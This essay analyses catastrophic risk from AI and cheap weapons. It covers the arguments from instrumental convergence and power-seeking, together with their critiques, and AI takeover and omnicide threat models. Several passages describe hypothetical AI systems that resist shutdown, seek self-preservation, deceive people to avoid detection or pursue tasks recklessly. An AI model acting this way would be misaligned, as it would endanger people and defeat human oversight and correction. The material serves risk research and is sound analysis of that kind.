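Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that the people AI could help most might not use it, because biological attacks may not appeal to them. The attacker could well get infected. Many violent people have military-style fantasies that a disease wouldn't satisfy, and a disease is hard to aim at the people an attacker hates. The work would also take months, even with AI explaining every step, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

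There is decent evidence that few people want mass death. People who want to kill strangers already have cars and fire, and in some countries guns, yet most cities go years without a massacre, and lack of skill can't be the reason. The psychologist Steven Pinker has used a similar argument against the astronomer Martin Rees, as Rees (2021) recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article they wrote together. Pinker says that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. Complex plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, defection or surveillance. AI could plausibly supply the knowledge, and someone who needs no accomplices can't be betrayed by them. Discipline is harder to supply, although people would need less of it if an AI system did more of the work.

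Amodei calls the lack of patience or interest "very flimsy protection", but his reasons vary in strength. One is that some killers are patient. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 spent a great deal of time and effort on their plan, and Aum was also persistent. But ideological terrorists usually have aims that a spreading disease would ruin. Rees and Pinker agree that governments and terrorist groups with specific goals will always hesitate to release something whose spread nobody can predict. Amodei answers that advances in biology may allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would weaken this restraint, though that is speculative for now.

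Amodei's better reason is that the kinds of violence murderers choose change over time. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and new ones often copied famous ones. In the 1990s and 2000s they became less common while mass shootings increased. He knows of no technological change that caused this, and thinks murderers were simply copying one another. If so, one notorious biological attack could inspire others, despite the present lack of interest.

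Amodei also says that even an extremely rare motive has to appear only once. That is true over a long enough period, but it matters how long. If only one in a hundred of the thousand would-be killers in the example above had the patience, ten would be left, and most of those might fail or get caught. A lack of patience could therefore cut the risk a hundredfold and delay an attack by many years, but the remaining risk would still be too large to ignore. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. He expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years.

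### Accidents

The motive factor in the formula for a deliberate attack is tiny, because almost nobody wants to kill millions of people. That factor doesn't apply to accidents. Anyone who handles something dangerous might make a mistake, so every user counts, even kind and conscientious ones. AI agents can also cause accidents by being careless, without being hostile.

Torres argues that far more people could cause a disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose, and worries about even a small percentage of the world's population having a home biology laboratory. If one person in a thousand had one in 2050, when Torres's source projects a population of 9.3 billion, there would be 9.3 million laboratories. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting a serious outbreak, there would be about nine outbreaks a year. The one-in-a-million figure is the weak point of this estimate,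 because most hobbyists would never touch anything that could start a pandemic, and a microbe that escapes by chance is usually less dangerous than one an attacker has chosen.

Professional laboratories have a record of mistakes. Anthrax that leaked from a Soviet weapons facility in 1979 killed at least 66 people. In 2007 a leak from the Pirbright site in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. A laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. Torres also cites a suggestion that a laboratory mistake in the 1970s may have led to the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

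Some researchers knowingly take such risks for the sake of a benefit. In 2011, groups in the Netherlands and the United States showed that they could make a bird flu virus more virulent and more transmissible. They did not want an outbreak, and justified the work as a way to prepare vaccines before a similar virus emerged naturally. Critics thought the danger of an escape outweighed the benefit. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the funding ban in 2017.

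### The wager between Rees and Pinker

Rees first wrote about these dangers in 2002, and offered a public bet that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400 for charity. He argued that doomsday predictions are easy to make and have so far proved false, and that any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. Rees thought that a long run of good years can make people overconfident, because a few rare disasters account for most of the total risk.

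Covid-19 then easily passed the threshold. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees immediately agreed to wait, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test, which Matt Ridley describes in *Wuhan wager*. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* (2024) that they took this test from the forecasting site Metaculus. Fewer than two agencies made that statement by the deadline, and Metaculus closed its question, *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020), with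 the answer "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

He doesn't think this settles the scientific question. Pinker told Ridley in late 2024 that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak. Ridley, who believes that the virus did leak, complains that most of the agencies had taken no position. But in *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, forecasters with strong records gave a natural origin a 75 per cent chance. The World Health Organization's advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to 23 of its original members in *COVID's origins*, an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

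The pandemic killed millions of people. If it began in a laboratory, a mistake has already caused a catastrophe without a destructive minority. Even on the forecasters' figures, a laboratory origin is far too likely to dismiss. But it would not show that the means of mass destruction are cheap, because the suspected source is a major research institute.

### Castle Bravo and hidden dangers

People who work with a dangerous virus know that it is dangerous, but people can also cause harm by underestimating a danger. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 6 megatons and at most 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

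Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered more calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom remarks that the scientists were lucky to make their mistake about Castle Bravo's yield and not about the atmosphere.

Bostrom calls the general danger a Type-0 vulnerability, meaning a technology with a hidden risk whose discovery leads by default to the accidental devastation of civilisation. The disaster must come from bad luck rather than rivalry. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would attribute that mainly to the rivalry. In a true Type-0 case, people would go ahead even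 if they were all cooperating, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists who have analysed this possibility say there is practically no chance of it happening. He adds that if it did happen, a flaw in their analysis would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinarily bad luck.

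A single well-meaning team could cause a disaster of this kind even with expensive equipment, so the argument about cheap means doesn't cover it. But cheap equipment could still make hidden dangers worse. Oppenheimer heard about Teller's worry, and he had the authority to order more calculations and a staff able to do them. Someone working alone with cheap equipment may have nobody to check their calculations.

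## The argument from power-seeking and the objections to it

Very few people want to kill on a huge scale. The best-known argument for AI catastrophe implies that a dangerous motive would be much more common among misaligned AI systems, because almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to seek power. If so, the motive factor in the earlier formula would be close to one for such systems, rather than one in a million, and their number would hardly matter.

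### Where instrumental convergence comes in

Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence contains two claims. The first is that things like resources and survival would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which he infers from the first, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom combines this with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. For example, a highly intelligent system might have making paperclips as its only final goal, and power would still help it achieve that goal.

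Carlsmith builds this into an argument with six premises. Each assumes the earlier ones are true, and all concern the period up to 2070.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
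3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

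In 2021 Carlsmith gave about a 5 per cent chance that all six premises of the power-seeking argument would come true, and a year later he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

Convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with almost any goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power (premise 3), and a system that ends up with the wrong goal will probably seek power to achieve it (premise 4). The other premises are about technology, economics, humanity's ability to resist, and what makes an outcome terrible.

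Carlsmith regards convergence as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions. Training might, for instance, teach a system never to consider plans that involve seizing power. But he suspects it would be difficult to make a system keep overlooking something useful if it understood the world well and planned hard for a bad goal. He also responds to the objection that most people are not especially hungry for power. He says this depends on their circumstances, since few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

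### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled the world as a set of states that an agent moves between. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward over time.

A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can either shut down and stay in the state "off" forever, or stay on and choose between two other permanent states, A and B. It cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which is worth what, so there are six possible ways to assign the values.

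| Off | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. In any row where shutting down is best, swapping the values of "off" and A gives a row where staying on is best. So staying on is best at least as often as shutting down, whatever three values one starts with.

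Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If the futures available after one move include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the move with more options as favour the other. They define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it can expect to do from there, averaged over the possible rewards. In the example, an agent that stays on gets the better of A and B, which is worth 2.67 on average, compared with 2 for "off".

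The tendency can become much stronger when the agent has more options. If an agent that stays on can choose among 99 final states, shutting down is best in only one arrangement of rewards in a hundred. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves that at least three-quarters of the rearrangements in one of the original examples favour avoiding shutdown, where the earlier bound was at least half. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

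The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents which care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. The danger to humanity depends much more on this conjecture than on the theorem.

### From keeping options to taking over

Thorstad objects that the argument needs a far stronger claim than Bostrom's to reach premises 5 and 6. This claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. By comparison, most people want some money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

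He makes three objections to using the theorem as support. The simplest is that it concerns whether a system will resist shutdown, not whether it will do anything terrible. Resistance matters a great deal only if the system is already doing something terrible. Also, power in Turner's sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too.

Another objection is that the problem might be easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had ten states in the example above, there would be twelve final states, and the best one would be in Dreamland in ten arrangements out of twelve. By the same counting that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland and stay there. A defender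 of the argument could accept that, but then adding Dreamland would be an easy fix. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them alike. That seems right, but then we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that rearranging an agent's values does not show how that agent will behave. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list, many more rearrangements favour crime. This does not make Thorstad likely to become a criminal, because the values he acquired in his upbringing were not random.

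This is a convincing criticism of the theorem, since nothing in its model corresponds to training. But it doesn't show that training will give AI systems decent values, which is what people who worry about misalignment doubt. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, as when an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. He thinks no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a takeover would require, though, and that many involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that language models understand instructions better than Russell's imagined machine, but a good answer in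 a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act on a long task with real power.

An earlier version of the critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), also raises a "wise fool" problem. Thorstad argues that theorists assume an agent is wise enough to defeat humanity, but model it in a way that leaves it too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. Bostrom would presumably answer that an agent can understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad replies that this lack of motivation needs a separate argument.

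### An agent with random desires

Thorstad doubts that AI systems' goals will be anything like random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that they might be, and asks what would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He randomly and independently sets how much Sia desires each way the world might turn out, and Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

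In a single decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, but Gallow finds three biases in more complicated cases.

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average over many outcomes, and averages tend to be middling. A certain option is more often extremely good or extremely bad, so it has a better chance of coming top when there are three or more to choose from. In one of Gallow's illustrations the chances for three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
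- In many simple cases Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a single fixed outcome. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping them is better two times in three.
- Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later. This is the same effect as in the example with A and B, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about the tendency itself.

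He finds no general bias towards resources, technology or greater intelligence, and the biases he does find can conflict with the usual list of instrumental goals. A more intelligent Sia would find its future choices harder to predict, so the preference for certainty counts against self-improvement. A preference for having later choices is also not the same as a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. All else equal, it will usually play, because playing can lead to more decisions.

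It is just as unclear what the biases would mean for humanity. Killing everyone might remove a threat to Sia's desires, but other agents create decisions, so a world without people might leave Sia with fewer to make. It would also be hard to predict how people would respond to the attempt. Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

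Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that real AI systems will not have random desires, so the question is whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have. This limits both Gallow's result and Turner's. For example, a company might train a system to increase the company's profits over five years. That goal is not random, and money and influence would help achieve it. Bales and colleagues also note that people might give a system power-seeking goals on purpose, which would be dangerous even if convergence were false.

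Even a system with a suitable goal may not pursue it without limit. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes having a goal from maximising it. A system could plan competently to keep Walmart profitable without searching for strange routes to profit, such as controlling people's brains. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw, so the market may not favour extreme maximisers. Grace also doubts that small errors in a system's values must be disastrous, since people's values differ too.

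A reader of the LessWrong essay *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* makes the best case on the other side. Companies want AI systems that can found businesses and run research programmes, even though nobody has a commercial reason to build one that kills everyone. The reader thinks such systems must care about the future and come up with unexpected ways to shape it. This argument about what people will choose to build looks stronger than any argument about the average reward function.

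### Trade and the law

Matthew Barnett and others object that even an agent that wants more power usually has a better way to get it than violence. A system that cares only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips, just as most people work for the resources they want. If it tried to take over the world instead, its plans might leak, especially if it needed allies, and it could be shut down. Fighting would also destroy wealth that it could have earned or bought.

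On this view, AI systems would have their own reasons to support the law. They would need protection from one another, and newer systems would eventually make each of them obsolete. A rule that the strong may take the property of the weak would then leave the older systems open to being robbed. Growing power would make a takeover easier but could also make it less worthwhile, because humans would no longer be much of a threat and the systems could get very rich without robbing humans.

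*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. AI systems and humans could then make many small deals, and the gains from trade would far exceed the gains from war. A right not to suffer needless harm, of the kind that some animals have, would do little for human safety.

The most careful reply is Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which grew partly out of an online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai. Goldstein starts from the same observation, that war is wasteful, and asks why wars happen anyway. In the standard bargaining model, two sides divide a pot of resources. Suppose the pot is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning it all in a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether it wins or not. Each side would then get 40 from war on average, so both should prefer any split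 that gives each more than 40.

Bargaining can still fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If both think they have a 70 per cent chance, each expects 60 from a war, and no split of 100 can satisfy them both. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely here, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought a war of this kind.

Bargaining can also fail because power shifts. Suppose humans expect the AI side's chance of winning a war to rise from 50 to 90 per cent next year. War would then be worth 80 to the AI side, so humans could hope to keep only about 20, whatever the two sides agree today, whereas fighting now is worth 40 to humans. A promise by the AI side not to use its future strength would solve the problem if humans believed it, but they would have little reason to. Goldstein adds that the two sides may find it hard to agree on limits to a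 war, such as sparing cities or civilians, if AI systems have no cities or civilians of their own.

His model covers AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He says it doesn't apply to much stronger ones, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. Much stronger systems are a problem for the trade argument too. Humans could in theory live off their capital after their labour had lost its value, but they would depend on institutions run by AI systems with little to gain from them. In human history, stronger groups have often taken land from weaker ones they could have traded with.

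Carlsmith has since given the objectors some ground. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that he had left convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. A system might have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He compares going rogue with the best alternative, and as a formula the comparison comes to something like this, where *s* is the chance of success. The system goes rogue if

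*s* × (value of the power gained − dislike of what it takes to get it) − (1 − *s*) × dislike of failing > value of the best alternative

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it and living on the run. Suppose she values the money at 10 in those circumstances, the lying and stealing at −4, getting caught at −8, and her present life at 2. Trying has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, less than the 2 she has now, so she stays honest. She would need a better than 71 per cent chance of success before she would try.

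If a superintelligent system could take over the world very easily and in many ways, most of these terms would no longer matter. It would have almost no reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a way that didn't violate its scruples. Even a slight preference for having the power would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds this situation worryingly plausible, especially if AI progress is fast, but he thinks the case is much less clear if takeover isn't this easy. So the argument from trade is fairly strong while AI systems are too weak to be confident of winning, and gets weaker as one system or a united group pulls ahead.

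### If the objections succeed

If Thorstad, Gallow and Barnett are all correct, there would be no general reason to expect most misaligned agents to be dangerous, which would be very good news about the risk of takeover.

But none of the three has ruled out exceptions. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fail. Barnett's argument applies to agents that weigh the downsides of their actions and want something other people can sell them. It doesn't cover an agent that wants destruction for its own sake or one that makes a mistake.

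Gallow's mathematics even implies that exceptions are possible, because for any option Sia has, however terrible, infinitely many sets of desires would make it the best one. If the desires are random and there are *n* options, the chance that Sia chooses any particular one is at least 1 in 2^(*n*−1). That minimum is 12.5 per cent for four options and about one in a million for 21. These figures are not estimates for real systems, because developers can train and test those systems and would try hard to make the worst choices much rarer.

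Rare choices matter much more if a single agent can kill millions of people without defeating anyone first. The LessWrong essay finds no strong theoretical or empirical basis for expecting AI systems to seek power, but it still allows for "unacceptable risks from reckless or malicious use".

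## How catastrophe could come without a general drive for power

Even if most AI systems have no reason to seize power, a few could still do enormous harm. Amodei finds this a more convincing reason to worry about misalignment than the pessimists' argument. They expect training on many different tasks to teach models that power helps with all of them, so capable models will inevitably try to take it. He thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He also disagrees with people who say that AI models can't do anything dangerous unprompted because developers train them to follow instructions.

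His main objection is that the pessimists imagine a model that has one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. Anthropic's research suggests that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the human writing they are trained on, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out the means from the goal.

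Amodei calls the remaining argument the "more moderate and more robust" version of the worry. Models develop all kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons. Some fraction of it will be coherent and persistent, especially as models get better at long tasks, and some fraction of that will be destructive, at first to individuals and later perhaps to humanity. The argument doesn't require predicting which behaviour it will be. Most people grow up believing they shouldn't hurt others, but something goes wrong with a few, and Amodei expects something similar with AI. He doesn't estimate either fraction, and he doesn't think misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

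Some critics think Amodei concedes too much. They argue that a system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for the work people want done, and that someone else could build a stronger system with that tendency. His defenders answer that a programming agent might understand that world domination would help it finish its code, and still just write the code because it was trained to. This seems plausible for language models. But if training can make an agent behave harmlessly even when seeking power would help it reach its goal, training can presumably also instill harmful habits that don't serve the goal.

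An agent without a general drive for power could cause a catastrophe in at least four ways. It might act on a delusion or a desire for destruction, pursue an ordinary task recklessly, obey a destructive person, or carry out a threat.

### A destructive aim or a delusion

Most of Amodei's examples don't depend on a general drive for power. A model trained on a lot of science fiction about AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. A model might take moral ideas to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals and have driven some species extinct. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat all other players. Or training might give it a personality that would count as paranoid, violent or psychotic in a human.

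An agent like this wants people dead, or wants something it thinks requires their deaths, and uses whatever means it can get. It does not have to want to survive, grow rich or govern anyone. The moral fanatic might not mind being deleted once it had finished, and the system that thinks it is in a game may have no plans for afterwards.

Amodei also mentions a borderline case, in which a model seeks power but not because of instrumental convergence. The model might be power-hungry simply because that is its persona, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they could achieve as one.

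An agent acting on a delusion has to hold it until it has carried out its plan. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer they worked, so a delusion that survives months of preparation may be rare, although Amodei expects coherence to increase with capability. Cheap means of mass destruction would make this much less reassuring, because if a single act is enough, the delusion only has to last a few minutes.

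### A reckless way of doing an ordinary task

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines people asking an AI system to fix climate change. The system designs a virus that kills much of the population, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm and because humans are the main obstacle to fixing the climate. Its only goal is to complete the task, and it can kill people without having their deaths as a goal if it gives those deaths too little weight.

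In another of Bengio's examples, a system turns most of the planet into a computer to get more processing power. Processing power would help with almost any goal, so this example involves convergence, unlike the virus example, where killing people helps with the climate but little else.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues mathematically that the problem is general. Developers can reward an agent for an outcome, such as curing cancer by any method, or for particular actions, such as doing what a human would do. Under conditions the paper calls natural, almost any outcome-based objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. The danger comes from extraordinary competence, so avoiding it means limiting what the agent can do.

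A toy example suggests why a more competent agent could be more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 would do the job better than any ordinary plan but kill millions of people. An agent that considers 100 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan. An agent that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it if it judges plans only by how well they do the job.

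The weak point is the assumption that the agent would judge plans only by how well they serve its goal. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the argument from power-seeking, which he thinks requires agents with "catastrophic underweighting", meaning that they see far too little wrong with disempowering people. He asks why anyone should expect developers to build and deploy agents this badly misaligned. The same question applies to killing people. A system that cared slightly too little about human life would not kill millions to reduce emissions, and GPT-4o readily saw what was wrong with Russell's cancer experiment. So it would take a serious failure of training to produce an agent that understood what was wrong with such a plan and carried it out anyway.

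An agent that doesn't understand what it is doing could cause a catastrophe without seeking power. The scientists behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test did not intend to poison anyone, and an AI system with good values could make the same kind of mistake.

### Obedience to a destructive person

Amodei supposes, for his second group of risks, that AI systems do exactly what people tell them, like a country of mercenaries. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult like Aum asking a superhuman AI to design a deadly virus and help release it. The AI needs no aim beyond doing what the user asks, and perhaps no ability to make long plans, because the cultist can do the planning. Bengio points out that people will probably be able to give such systems goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give them a terrible one.

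Progress on alignment may reduce the risk of an AI takeover while increasing the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a badly misaligned system would be useless to someone with a long and elaborate plan, such as setting up a dictatorship, because the plan requires a very capable AI that reliably does what its operator wants. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the two risks may even be anti-correlated, in that learning that a takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely.

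A single attack requires less reliable obedience from an AI than a dictatorship does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that partial alignment may be enough for one instance of misuse, and that with a very powerful system one instance could be catastrophic. If the means of mass destruction are cheap, an AI that obeys its user only some of the time may still be obedient enough to help carry out such an attack.

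In principle, a system that gave weight to the interests of everyone its actions might affect, not only its user's, would refuse to help the cultist. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to bad people as well as good ones. Training for harmlessness is supposed to counteract this, but users keep finding ways around it.

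A comment on the essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that to prevent misuse, developers must first control the system, so that it doesn't cause harm on its own account whoever is giving the orders, and then also stop people with bad intentions from directing it. If that is correct, the system's obedience to such people is a problem to solve in addition to control, not an easier alternative to it.

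### A threat that someone carries out

Someone who threatens mass destruction usually wants something else, such as money, a concession or protection from attack, and if the threat works, nobody dies. But if it fails, carrying it out will probably gain nothing, so a rational opponent may not believe it. One way to make the threat believable is to give up in advance the choice of whether to carry it out. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, for example, was meant to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if the country's leaders were dead. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes threats of total destruction as a natural end state of arms races. Such threats help explain why people who don't want to end the world might build something that could.

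*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells two stories of this kind. In one, governments program their red lines into huge fleets of AI-controlled drones, partly to look tough. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones respond automatically and cross another, and leaders who want to stop look weak to their own people. The war eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, robotics companies are fighting their governments. One company secretly develops a biological weapon, along with a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the weapon and uses the vaccine to bargain for its employees' safety, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

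Cheap weapons would let many more actors make threats like these. Nielsen thinks that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid nuclear war, but that a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors can't. Suppose each actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of carrying out its threat. The annual risk that at least one does so is 0.9 per cent with nine actors and 63 per cent with a thousand.

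This is the closest of the four cases to power-seeking, because a threat is an attempt to gain influence that others have not approved. But the agent may want to influence only one decision, which doesn't require a general desire for power. An extortionist, for example, may want only a single payment.

### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman's stories come from their classification of "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort cases into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and give a story for each. The last column of the table below compares these with the four possibilities above.

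| Who intends to kill | What happens | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve | Gradual loss of power, with no single attack |
| States | Automated red lines lead to world war | A threat carried out |
| Institutions | A company releases a disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine | A threat carried out |
| Individuals | People rehearse the murder of everyone in simulated worlds, then do it | A destructive aim, with AI assistants |
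| AI systems | An AI that fears being shut down takes over, and humans are later exterminated | Power-seeking |

A case that fits several categories goes into the first one that fits. If a plan to kill only some people ends up killing nearly everyone, the result counts as intentional, by analogy with the legal rule that someone who kills a bystander while trying to murder someone else is still a murderer.

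The five categories cover every possible case, but this doesn't make any of the stories likely. Critch and Tsimerman present them only as possibilities to avoid. The classification is useful here because it separates intent to kill from power-seeking. In the first story, machines gain nearly all the power although nobody means to kill anyone, while in the fourth, people set out to kill everybody without wanting to rule. Only the stories about the company and the individuals look much like the cheap-means argument, since the war between states requires tens of millions of drones and the other two stories require control of whole economies.

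### Plans still need means

An agent with no general drive for power can still work out what it needs for a specific plan. If the deluded system needs several months of laboratory work, it will want money, equipment and secrecy, and will want to keep running until it finishes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines the convergence claim as the view that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power by default. Someone can reject that claim and still expect this agent to steal money for its plan.

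During a long plan, a deluded agent could behave much like one that seeks power for its own sake, by taking resources nobody gave it, hiding its work and resisting interruption. Monitoring designed to catch power-seeking could therefore catch the deluded agent too. A short plan leaves much less to notice. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, where anyone can build a bomb in an afternoon, there would be hardly any suspicious behaviour before the explosion.

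### When self-preservation protects people

Convergence can also make an agent less dangerous. AI systems depend on electricity, computer chips and repairs, and for now people provide all of these. An agent that wants to survive therefore has a strong reason not to wreck the society that keeps it running.

The RAND Corporation studied what an AI would need to cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, RAND listed four requirements: the AI would have to aim at extinction, and be able to connect with key physical systems, survive without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people to avoid detection. An agent that didn't care about surviving wouldn't need to be able to run without maintainers, at least if it finished its work before the power failed.

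This protection might be temporary. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the AI systems that now rule keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained while secretly building a robot economy that can run without people. Once it is ready, the AI systems use the humans as raw material.

It also works only on agents that want to survive. The moral fanatic and the obedient assistant may not, and Torres likewise considers people who are willing to die the most worrying. So if the critics of convergence are right and few AI systems care about survival, a takeover is less likely, but most systems also lack one reason for restraint. Even an agent that wants to survive would have less reason to avoid a smaller catastrophe. An attack that killed ten million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would leave most of the world's power stations running.

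This isn't a good reason to give AI systems a desire to survive. Bengio argues that developers should avoid doing so, and a system without that desire is easier to stop if someone notices the problem in time.

### One success or lasting control

To take over the world, an agent has to overcome governments, armies and rival AI systems and then stay in control, whereas causing a catastrophe may require only one success. Suppose a takeover requires winning ten separate contests. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of winning each has only a 35 per cent chance of winning all ten. An agent that wants only destruction, and has a 10 per cent chance of success at each attempt, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, nearly twice the first agent's chance of taking over.

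Amodei also argues that a majority of well-behaved AI systems might not be enough to keep the others in check, because even a small fraction of misaligned instances may be able to use technologies that favour attackers.

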